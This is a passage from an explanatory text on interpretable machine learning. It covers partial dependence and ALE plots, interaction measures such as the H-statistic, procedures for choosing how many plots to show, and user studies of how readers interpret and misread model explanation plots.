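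Whether a set of plots adequately represents the model therefore depends on the feature distribution as well as the plots. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) reports a similar dependence for importance scores, where correlations between features can change the terms of the decomposition enough to change the features' ranking.

### How complex the plots have to be

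Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, use the same idea to compare models before anyone draws a plot. They compute three numbers:

- The number of features used. For each feature, the procedure replaces its value in a sample of cases with values from other cases. If any prediction changes, the model uses the feature.
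- Interaction strength, the share of variance that the ALE curves fail to reproduce. It is zero for a model without interactions.
- Main effect complexity. The procedure approximates each ALE curve by straight segments until they reproduce 95 percent of its variance, counts the parameters, and averages the counts, with more weight for curves that vary more.

In the worked example, the model uses two features and has an interaction strength of 0.007. Two segments are enough to describe the ALE curve of x1, a flat one to the left of zero and one with a slope of about 2 to the right. The curve of x2 is a symmetrical parabola, so its average slope of zero would be a misleading summary.

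Molnar and colleagues searched through six kinds of model for predicting the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept the 27 models that offered the best compromises between accuracy and the three measures. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
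| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

Eleven ALE curves describe the support vector machine completely but reproduce only 36 percent of the variance of the most accurate model. A model with weaker interactions is sometimes just as accurate. On data about the age of abalone, a random forest and a support vector machine had the same error, but the interaction strength was 0.30 for the forest and 0.12 for the support vector machine.

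*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) calculates the share of features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is not consistently upward or downward. With the two dummies included, the worked example uses two of four features, has one interacting pair out of six, and has two features with effects in both directions. These counts stay the same whatever the correlation is because they depend only on the formula, whereas interaction strength also depends on the population.

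### Finding the pairs that interact

Interaction strength is a single number for the whole model, so the analyst cannot use it to choose which pairs of features to plot. In 2004, Hooker proposed measuring how much worse the best approximation to the model becomes when none of its terms may contain all the features in a chosen group. If the approximation gets only slightly worse, the analyst can leave out every plot that combines all of those features.

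The H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, is more widely available in software. For features j and k,

H² = Σᵢ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

where the sums run over the cases and all three PD functions are centred. For x1 and x2 in the worked example, the numerator corresponds to a variance of 1.81 and the denominator to 5.11, so H² is 0.354. That is the share that the two PD curves failed to reproduce. An analyst who uses PD would call this a strong interaction, and one who uses ALE would call it negligible.

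Friedman and Popescu search for interactions in stages. They first use a version of the statistic that tests whether a feature interacts with any other. For the features that pass, the pairwise version identifies their partners, and a three-feature version tests whether two pairs are part of a three-way interaction. They tried this on 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the target. The search found the one true three-way interaction and the one true two-way interaction, with no false positives.

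H² is rarely exactly zero, even when there is no true interaction. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare it with values from artificial data sets that contain no interactions. Goldstein and colleagues later constructed data sets in the same way for their visual test.

### False alarms

H² can be large for a pair of features that hardly affects the predictions. If a model fitted to the worked example picked up a little noise in the dummies, their two-feature PD might have a variance of 0.001, of which 0.0008 is interaction. H² would then be 0.8, more than twice the value for x1 and x2, although this interaction makes up less than 0.02 percent of the variance of the predictions.

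*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) reports this problem for boosted trees fitted to a standard test function whose only interaction is between x1 and x2. The H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest and missed the true pair. The paper's alternative measures a feature's importance by how much its PD curve varies, then measures how much that importance changes when another feature is fixed at different values. This method ranked the true pair first.

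A simpler correction is to drop the denominator. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, repeated the test with a random forest and 1,000 cases. The ordinary H-statistic detected the true interaction, but also many strong false ones among the irrelevant features. The false interactions mostly disappeared when Inglis et al. used the square root of the average numerator, which is in the units of the prediction. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model if the aim is to find influential interactions, as it is when choosing plots.

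Correlation between features causes a different kind of false alarm, which this correction does not remove. When Inglis and colleagues gave two features with separate effects a correlation of about 0.92, the corrected statistic showed a moderate interaction between them. Extrapolation in PD is part of the cause, but a model can also contain an interaction that the true relationship lacks, because when two features move together, a curved effect of one looks much like an interaction between them. Whether to plot such an interaction depends on whether the plots are meant to describe the model or the true relationship.

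### Importance scores based on ALE

Zhu and Apley avoid most of the extrapolation. Their main-effect score for a feature is the variance of its ALE curve. Their total score also includes interactions. To compute it, they keep the changes in prediction within each interval separate, rather than averaging them as ALE does, and link one change from each interval into a path. Each path is a curve, and the score is the variance over all the curves. In the simplest version, the first path joins the smallest change from each interval, the next path joins the second smallest, and so on.

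| Feature | Main, correlation 0.9 | Total, correlation 0.9 | Main, correlation 0 | Total, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| x2 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With correlated features, each total exceeds its main-effect score by 0.19, which is the variance of the local slopes that RHALE counts as heterogeneity. With uncorrelated features, the gap is 1. When the gap is large, the analyst will need other plots to supplement the feature's curve.

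The simplest version overstates interactions in jagged models such as random forests, because it sorts changes by size and so joins all the smallest random errors together. A second version joins changes from cases with similar values of the other features, so the errors partly cancel.

Zhu and Apley also suggest checking for interactions of three or more features by computing the share of the model that all the ALE curves and two-feature ALE surfaces together reproduce. If this share is well below 100 percent, no selection of two-feature plots can be complete.

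### A procedure with a stopping rule

These measures fit together into a procedure:

1. Choose the cases, the output scale and a tolerance, such as 5 percent of the variance.
2. Rank the features by a total score, and set aside those with scores near zero.
3. Draw one curve for each remaining feature, and compute the share that the curves reproduce, preferably on cases that did not help to draw them.
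4. If too much is missing, compute the share that all pairs would reproduce. If that is enough, add the strongest pairs one at a time until the remainder is within the tolerance.
5. If pairs are not enough, find out where the errors are, for example by fitting a small decision tree to the squared errors. Split the curves by region there, or add slices through the cases with the largest errors.
6. Stop at the tolerance, and report the share reproduced along with the plots. If a readable number of plots does not reach it, report that instead.

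The ranking in the second step must include interactions. In Goldstein and colleagues' three-feature example, where the sign of x3 reverses the effect of x2, a ranking by main effects would keep only x1, which has almost no influence. All three curves together explain 0.2 percent of the variance of the noiseless function, and adding the joint plot of x2 and x3 raises this to 100 percent. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that many popular methods, including LIME and Shapley values, do not separate main effects from interactions.

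For a smooth interaction, the choice between the fourth and fifth steps is partly a matter of taste. In the worked example with uncorrelated features, the two curves reproduce 60 percent. Replacing the curve for x1 with two regional curves, split at x2 = 0, raises this to 85 percent, and using four regional curves raises it to about 95 percent. A single heat map of x1 and x2 is exact, but many readers find four lines easier to use.

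A tolerance set as a share of variance is looser than it sounds. If the plots miss 5 percent of the variance, the typical error is 22 percent of the standard deviation, or about $22,000 for house prices with a standard deviation of $100,000. It is also sensible to limit the largest errors, because every plot can badly misrepresent a group that makes up 1 percent of the cases without exceeding the tolerance.

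### Layouts for the strongest pairs

Seventeen features form 136 pairs, too many to inspect one by one. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022) describe *vivid*, an R package that narrows them down. Its heat map has one row and one column per feature, with each feature's importance on the diagonal and each pair's interaction strength in the other cells. By default, a feature's importance is the average increase in the model's error over four random shuffles of that feature's values.

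The order of the rows strongly affects how readable the heat map is. The package first clusters the features so that those with strong interactions are neighbours. It then scores each feature by a weighted sum of its importance and its strongest interaction, and moves features with high scores towards the top left. A network plot shows the same numbers as circles and connecting lines, and the user can hide the lines for interactions below a threshold.

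Each remaining line in the network represents a pair of features to show in a two-feature PD plot. The zigzag layout arranges these plots so that each shares an axis with the next. To order them, the software looks for an Eulerian path, a route that travels along every line, giving priority to the strongest available line at each step. Hurley (2015), in *Discussion of "Visualizing Statistical Models"*, contrasts this path with a Hamiltonian path, which visits every node. The Eulerian path suits the layout because every pair needs a plot. Sometimes the route has to repeat a line or add an extra one.

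For a random forest that predicted the number of new students at 777 American colleges from 17 features, the zigzag needed six plots. The strongest interactions were among the numbers of full-time undergraduates, applications and acceptances. Inglis and colleagues concluded that these interactions were probably spurious, because the three features are highly correlated and their joint PD plots looked like sums of two rising effects. The package can draw a matrix with PD plots above the diagonal and scatterplots of the data below it, which makes such cases easy to spot.

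A second example used boosted trees to predict cervical cancer from the records of 858 women. The number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted diseases each had low importance but a strong interaction score, so selecting by importance alone would have dropped them. But their joint plot in the zigzag was flat. The scores are best used to choose candidates to check in the plots.

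The H-statistic is also slow to compute. Inglis and colleagues used only 30 randomly chosen cases for the cancer model, which took 16 seconds, and 20 for the college model, which took 79 seconds. Samples this small give noisy rankings. Inglis and colleagues also chose the threshold for the cancer network by looking at a histogram of the scores, so the number of plots does not correspond to any stated share of the model. Computing that share for the selected plots would be useful.

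### Response grid plots

An analyst can show all the features at a few levels each instead of selecting pairs. Barton demonstrated a layout for up to nine features in a 2026 talk, *Response Grid Plots for Model-Agnostic Explainable AI*. Three features set a disk's position in a small cube, three more set the small cube's position in a larger cube, and the last three set the larger cube's position in a still larger one. The area of each disk represents the prediction. Nine features at two levels each produce 512 disks.

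Barton's first example is a virus simulation with four inputs at three levels each, which gives 81 disks. Vaccination greatly reduces infections when the virus is highly infectious and makes little difference otherwise. Its effect also shrinks when people are contagious for fewer days or more of them quarantine. No set of two-feature plots could show this four-feature interaction in full.

The plot is complete only at the chosen levels and would not show a jump or a peak between two of them, although Barton calls it a complete explanation of the model. The number of disks also grows quickly as features are added. For a neural network that predicts medical insurance premiums, a grid over six features had 1,280 points and was too crowded to read. Height had almost no effect, so Barton averaged over it, which left 320 disks.

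On the smaller grid, the model predicted negative premiums for some young people with transplants and several operations. Among the 986 people in the data, only one 18-year-old had a transplant, and the youngest person with several operations was 49. Barton found that these grid points were only slightly farther from the data than the others, and he considered the evidence of a poor fit inconclusive. But no insurer charges a negative premium, so these predictions are wrong regardless of their distance from the data.

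The share of variance would never have revealed this error, because it gives no weight to combinations of feature values that do not occur. A grid weights every combination equally, so it complements the stopping rule well when the model may be applied to unusual cases. When features are correlated, however, it is a poor guide to typical cases.

### A few local models that cover the data

A set of representative local models can replace a set of plots. LIME's designers proposed submodular pick, which chooses such a set by selecting local explanations that involve important features but differ from one another. It works only with scores for single features, which ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen and colleagues, does not need. One of ExplainReduce's objectives is coverage, defined as the share of cases for which at least one selected model has an error below a limit ε.

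Finding the best set of k models is computationally hard. ExplainReduce's greedy method always adds the model that covers the most new cases, but it still reaches at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible coverage. This guarantee is 75 percent for two models, 67 percent for five, and never less than 63 percent. It holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that each model adds less when the set already covers more.

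In the worked example, greedy selection can cover fewer cases than the best set of the same size. With tangent planes as the local models and an error limit of 0.5, each plane covers a stretch 1.15 wide along the diagonal, if we ignore the small spread of the cases around it. Greedy selection first picks the plane at (0, 0), which covers 45 percent of the cases. Adding a second plane next to it raises coverage to 69 percent, but two planes placed evenly on either side of zero would cover 76 percent. A third plane, on the other side of the first, brings greedy coverage to 92 percent.

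In experiments by Seppäläinen and colleagues, the greedy method came much closer to the best possible set than the guarantee requires. A version that gives equal weight to coverage and average error had nearly the same coverage as the one that maximises coverage alone. On the census income data, it matched or exceeded submodular pick in both coverage and accuracy.

The same data show why coverage and average error can disagree. The global linear model did better than the local models on new cases, but it was within the error limit for only about 60 percent of the training cases, fewer than the local models covered. Coverage also doesn't measure how large the errors are outside the limit. Five local models with high coverage summarise the common rules well but may be useless for the rest.

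### When no short series is enough

For some functions, no series of low-dimensional plots can show how the features determine the prediction. Suppose a model multiplies the signs of ten independent features, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and so predicts 1 or −1. Every PD plot of nine or fewer features is flat, because all the variance is in the term that contains all ten.

Hiabu and colleagues give a milder example, x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4. Average Shapley values rank x1 and x3 equally and the other two lower, but don't show the interactions. The decomposition shows that x1 has only a main effect, x2 and x4 have only interactions, and x3 has both. If the features are independent and standard normal, the four main-effect curves reproduce 29 percent of the variance. Adding all six pair plots raises this to only 43 percent, and the remaining 57 percent comes from the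 three-way interaction among x2, x3 and x4.

There is reason to expect better from many models. Hegland and Pestov show in *Additive models in high dimensions* that sums of terms that each use only a few features can approximate functions of many features well, if those functions meet suitable smoothness conditions. But without further restrictions on the function, allowing more features per term does not guarantee a better approximation. Trees and other models with jumps do not meet the smoothness conditions, so the share has to be measured for each model.

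If the share stays low, the analyst can check whether the model needs its complicated interactions. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues compare an unrestricted model with one that may not use a particular interaction in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. If the restricted model predicts the real targets equally well, the analyst can switch to it and draw fewer plots. In the wine data, limiting interaction strength to 0.2 raised the mean absolute error from 0.41 to 0.52, so the interactions did matter. An analyst who keeps the more accurate wine model has to describe it case by case or region by region, because its eleven curves leave out almost two-thirds of the variance.

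## What readers conclude from the plots

The share of variance that a set of plots reproduces is what a reader could recover by reading every curve exactly and adding the values correctly. Real readers are less precise, and they add their own explanations. Researchers have measured whether people like a plot, whether they can use it to predict the model's output, and whether it helps them notice a planted fault. A plot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

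### What ratings miss

Researchers often test new tools with only a small usability study. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two experts thought aloud while using the tool to find the most important features and the class with the most errors, then filled in usability questionnaires. Such a study can reveal a confusing layout, but not whether the tool helps readers understand the model better than another plot would.

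In a longer study, with sessions of an hour and a half, twelve data scientists at a large technology company used an interactive display for GAMs. The display links each feature's curve, drawn above a histogram of the data, to a chart of how the features add up to one case's prediction. All twelve successfully answered questions about two models, and their average ratings of the tool ranged from 6.0 to 6.7 out of 7. Participants new to machine learning preferred to look at single cases, more experienced ones used the curves more, and the most experienced moved easily between the two.

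However, the study did not compare the display with another, and participants were eager to explain what they saw before asking whether it was correct. GAMs are also a favourable test because, unlike PD curves, their curves add up to the model's exact output.

Preferences can also differ between groups that perform about equally well. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a model of survival on the Titanic, along with PD plots and several displays from SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values. Experts liked the denser displays, and one called the PD plots the most helpful, while novices found such plots cluttered or confusing. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices scored 80.9 percent and the experts 74.2 percent. The gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Both groups rated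 their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Participants could answer by running their own code, so the scores don't measure the plots alone.

### Predicting the model's output

The user study of CALM, the model that gives a feature several curves, comes closer to testing prediction. CALM's advantage over heat maps rests on two questions about bicycle rentals. For one, participants had to say how far the hour must advance for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals. With CALM's curves, 40 percent of the 25 participants answered correctly, compared with 12 percent with the heat maps. On the other question, 68 percent answered correctly with CALM and 56 percent with the heat maps, a difference of only three people.

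*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that even the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did worse with the heat maps, scoring 31 percent, compared with 65 percent with the curves. Participants also found the curves easier to use, so their opinions matched their accuracy in this study. But the questions on CALM's curves always came first, after a warm-up on which participants scored 83 percent, and two questions about one feature are limited evidence for preferring curves to heat maps in general.

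### Noticing a planted fault

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked 11 data scientists to examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six participants used the curves of a GAM, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted tree model. Kaur and colleagues had altered the data in four ways:

| Change to the data | Participants who noticed |
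|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for 10 percent of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

These numbers are low given that the questions pointed participants to the affected features and any mention of confusion or suspicion was enough for credit. The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at 38, and one participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. With so few participants, the true detection rate for the age fault could be from about 11 to 69 percent, but even at 69 percent, many analysts would miss it.

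Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw importance rankings and single-case explanations with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they looked at the content of the plots. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the other participants did, and the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, only about a third rated the model's readiness as neutral or low.

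Participants with more experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Those who used the GAM read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. The survey can't show whether this difference came from the plots or the models, because SHAP was applied to a different model, not to the GAM.

Showing people more of a model doesn't necessarily help them catch its errors. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people could more easily predict the output of a model with few features, but that too much information about how the model worked could lead people to follow it even when it was wrong.

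### Reading projections and maps

An online experiment with 108 graduates tested how well people can tell which features separate two clusters. Participants had 60 seconds to tick every feature that contributed more than average to the gap between the clusters. The data had four or six features, and each participant used three displays twice: static plots of principal components, a grand tour, and a radial tour, which changes the weight of one chosen feature. Ticking a feature raised the score if its share of the gap was above average and lowered it otherwise, by the square of the difference between that share and the average.

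When only one feature contributed to the gap, the estimated score was 0.10 with PCA. The radial tour raised it by 0.14 and the grand tour by 0.06, though the grand tour's increase may be due to chance. Participants also preferred the radial tour. But when two features contributed unequally to the gap, the radial tour's advantage almost disappeared.

The scoring may explain part of that loss. With four features and no noise, a perfect answer scores about 0.56 when one feature accounts for the whole gap, but only about 0.16 for the unequal mixture. The clusters were groups in simulated data, but readers face the same task when colours show a classifier's predictions.

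Interactive rotation did even better in a test from *The Subspace Voyager* (2016), which describes a tool for exploring three-dimensional views of high-dimensional data. All participants found a stick hidden inside a cloud of points by rotating the cloud, in 48 seconds on average, but none found it using a scatterplot matrix. The task strongly favoured rotation because the stick was visible only from an oblique angle. Two trained coders who compared displays of 75 data sets found that interactive 3D scatterplots helped in very few cases.

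The evidence that people misread t-SNE and UMAP plots comes mainly from published analyses. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers often use PCA to identify clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP suit that task better. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes criticism of a UMAP plot published by a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers. The plot was coloured by self-reported race, and its seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact. These cases show that experts make such mistakes in print, but not how often a typical reader makes them.

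None of these experiments used decision maps, and the LCIP study tested image editing, so none of this work shows whether people can predict a classifier's output from a decision map.

### Recurrent misreadings

Many readers don't know what the vertical axis measures. Kaur and colleagues asked survey participants to explain the score axis of a feature's GAM curve or SHAP dependence plot, which shows the feature's Shapley value for each case. Only 1.9 percent explained it correctly, 7.5 percent were partly correct, 43 percent just repeated the axis title, and almost half did not understand the plot. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

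Readers can also mistake the height of a centred PD or ALE curve for the average prediction. In the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the ALE curve for x1 has a height of 3.35 at x1 = 2, while the average prediction for cases there is 7.3.

Readers also treat effects in a model as causal effects in the world. One survey participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. In the Titanic study, a novice explained the effect of age by pointing to who got into the lifeboats. Both explanations may be true, but the plots contain no evidence for them.

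In medicine, using PD plots to answer causal questions could lead to the wrong treatment, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against it. One of its plots shows the predicted risk of heart disease rising steeply once ST depression, a dip in the heart's electrical trace, exceeds 2 millimetres. The dip can be a sign of poor blood supply to the heart, so a treatment that removed only the dip would leave the disease in place.

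A third mistake is to trust a curve where there are no data. Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit this by changing the model's predictions only where there are almost no data. The PD plot then looks harmless, but real cases get the same predictions as before.

Cautious readers can also make mistakes, such as blaming the plot for a strange curve that accurately shows a bad model. In the study by Naqvi and colleagues, several experts noticed oddities that may have come from overfitting to unusual cases, but they blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two correctly attributed the problem to the data or the model.

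### Which design aids have evidence behind them

Marking where the data lie is easy and sensible. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing a bar chart of the number of cases below a PD curve, aligned with its horizontal axis. The twelve data scientists who used the interactive GAM display consulted its histograms when they explained a curve. But none of these experiments compared the same curve with and without data marks, or with and without masking of the regions without data. Masking is probably more effective because it removes the curve from those regions, whereas a reader can overlook a histogram.

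The caption should state whether an uncertainty band shows sampling error in the curve, differences between refitted models or differences between cases, because even experienced readers can misread it. In a study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows interactions around a single case, the uncertainty display initially confused the participants, who had a lot of experience with machine learning. One thought it showed how uncertain the model was about its prediction. All of them eventually understood it, but they found the display of interactions harder.

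For nonlinear maps, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* proposes taking the median of many projections, or slightly perturbing the data before each run. This could reveal clusters that depend on chance, but it can't expose every false gap of the kind Bergam and colleagues described.

The evidence for linked views is mostly indirect. In the GAM study, all twelve participants moved between curves and single cases, and they said they couldn't imagine answering the questions without interaction, but some initially thought the chart for a single case described the whole model. The study had no group that used separate, static plots, so it can't show that linking the views improved the answers. The radial tour experiment provides stronger evidence because it compared displays on a task with known answers.

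### A prediction test for one's own readers

Analysts can run a small test with colleagues or clients before relying on a set of plots:

1. Choose about ten cases that did not help to draw the plots. Most should be typical, but include a few for which the plots reproduce the model poorly. Add one or two feature combinations without data, for which the right answer is "the plots can't tell".
2. Ask for the model's prediction in each case. For some cases, also ask how the prediction changes when one feature moves by a given amount.
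3. Give each reader two sets of plots, with different cases for each. Vary the order of the sets and which cases go with which set. One set can be a plain table of example predictions, to find out whether the plots help at all.
4. Plant one fault, such as two swapped feature names. At the end, ask whether the model is ready for use and why, then reveal the fault.
5. Compare the answers with the model's predictions, and with the values that an exact reading of the plots would give.

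It is best to watch participants as they read the plots, since they may use generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of participants after finding that most were doing so.

The last step separates the reader's errors from those of the plots. In the worked example, an exact reader starts from the mean prediction of 1.4 and adds the heights of the two centred curves:

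| Case (x1, x2) | Model | Exact reading, PD | Exact reading, ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| (−2, −1.5) | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |

If a reader of the ALE curves answers 0, 2, 6 and 1, the average error is 0.9. An exact reading has an average error of 0.2, so most of the reader's error comes from misreading the plot. Gridlines or a worked example in the caption might help. An exact reading of the PD curves has an average error of about 1.5, which training the reader would not reduce, so a reader of those curves needs different plots. At (2, −2), where there are no data, exact readings of both sets of curves are far too high, and a reader who confidently gives a number there has missed the gap in the data.

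Ten readers are enough to detect a large difference between two sets of plots, because if the sets were equally good, nine or more of the ten would do better with the same set only about 2 percent of the time. But ten are too few to measure how often people miss a fault, because even if none of them notices it, up to about a quarter of all readers might.
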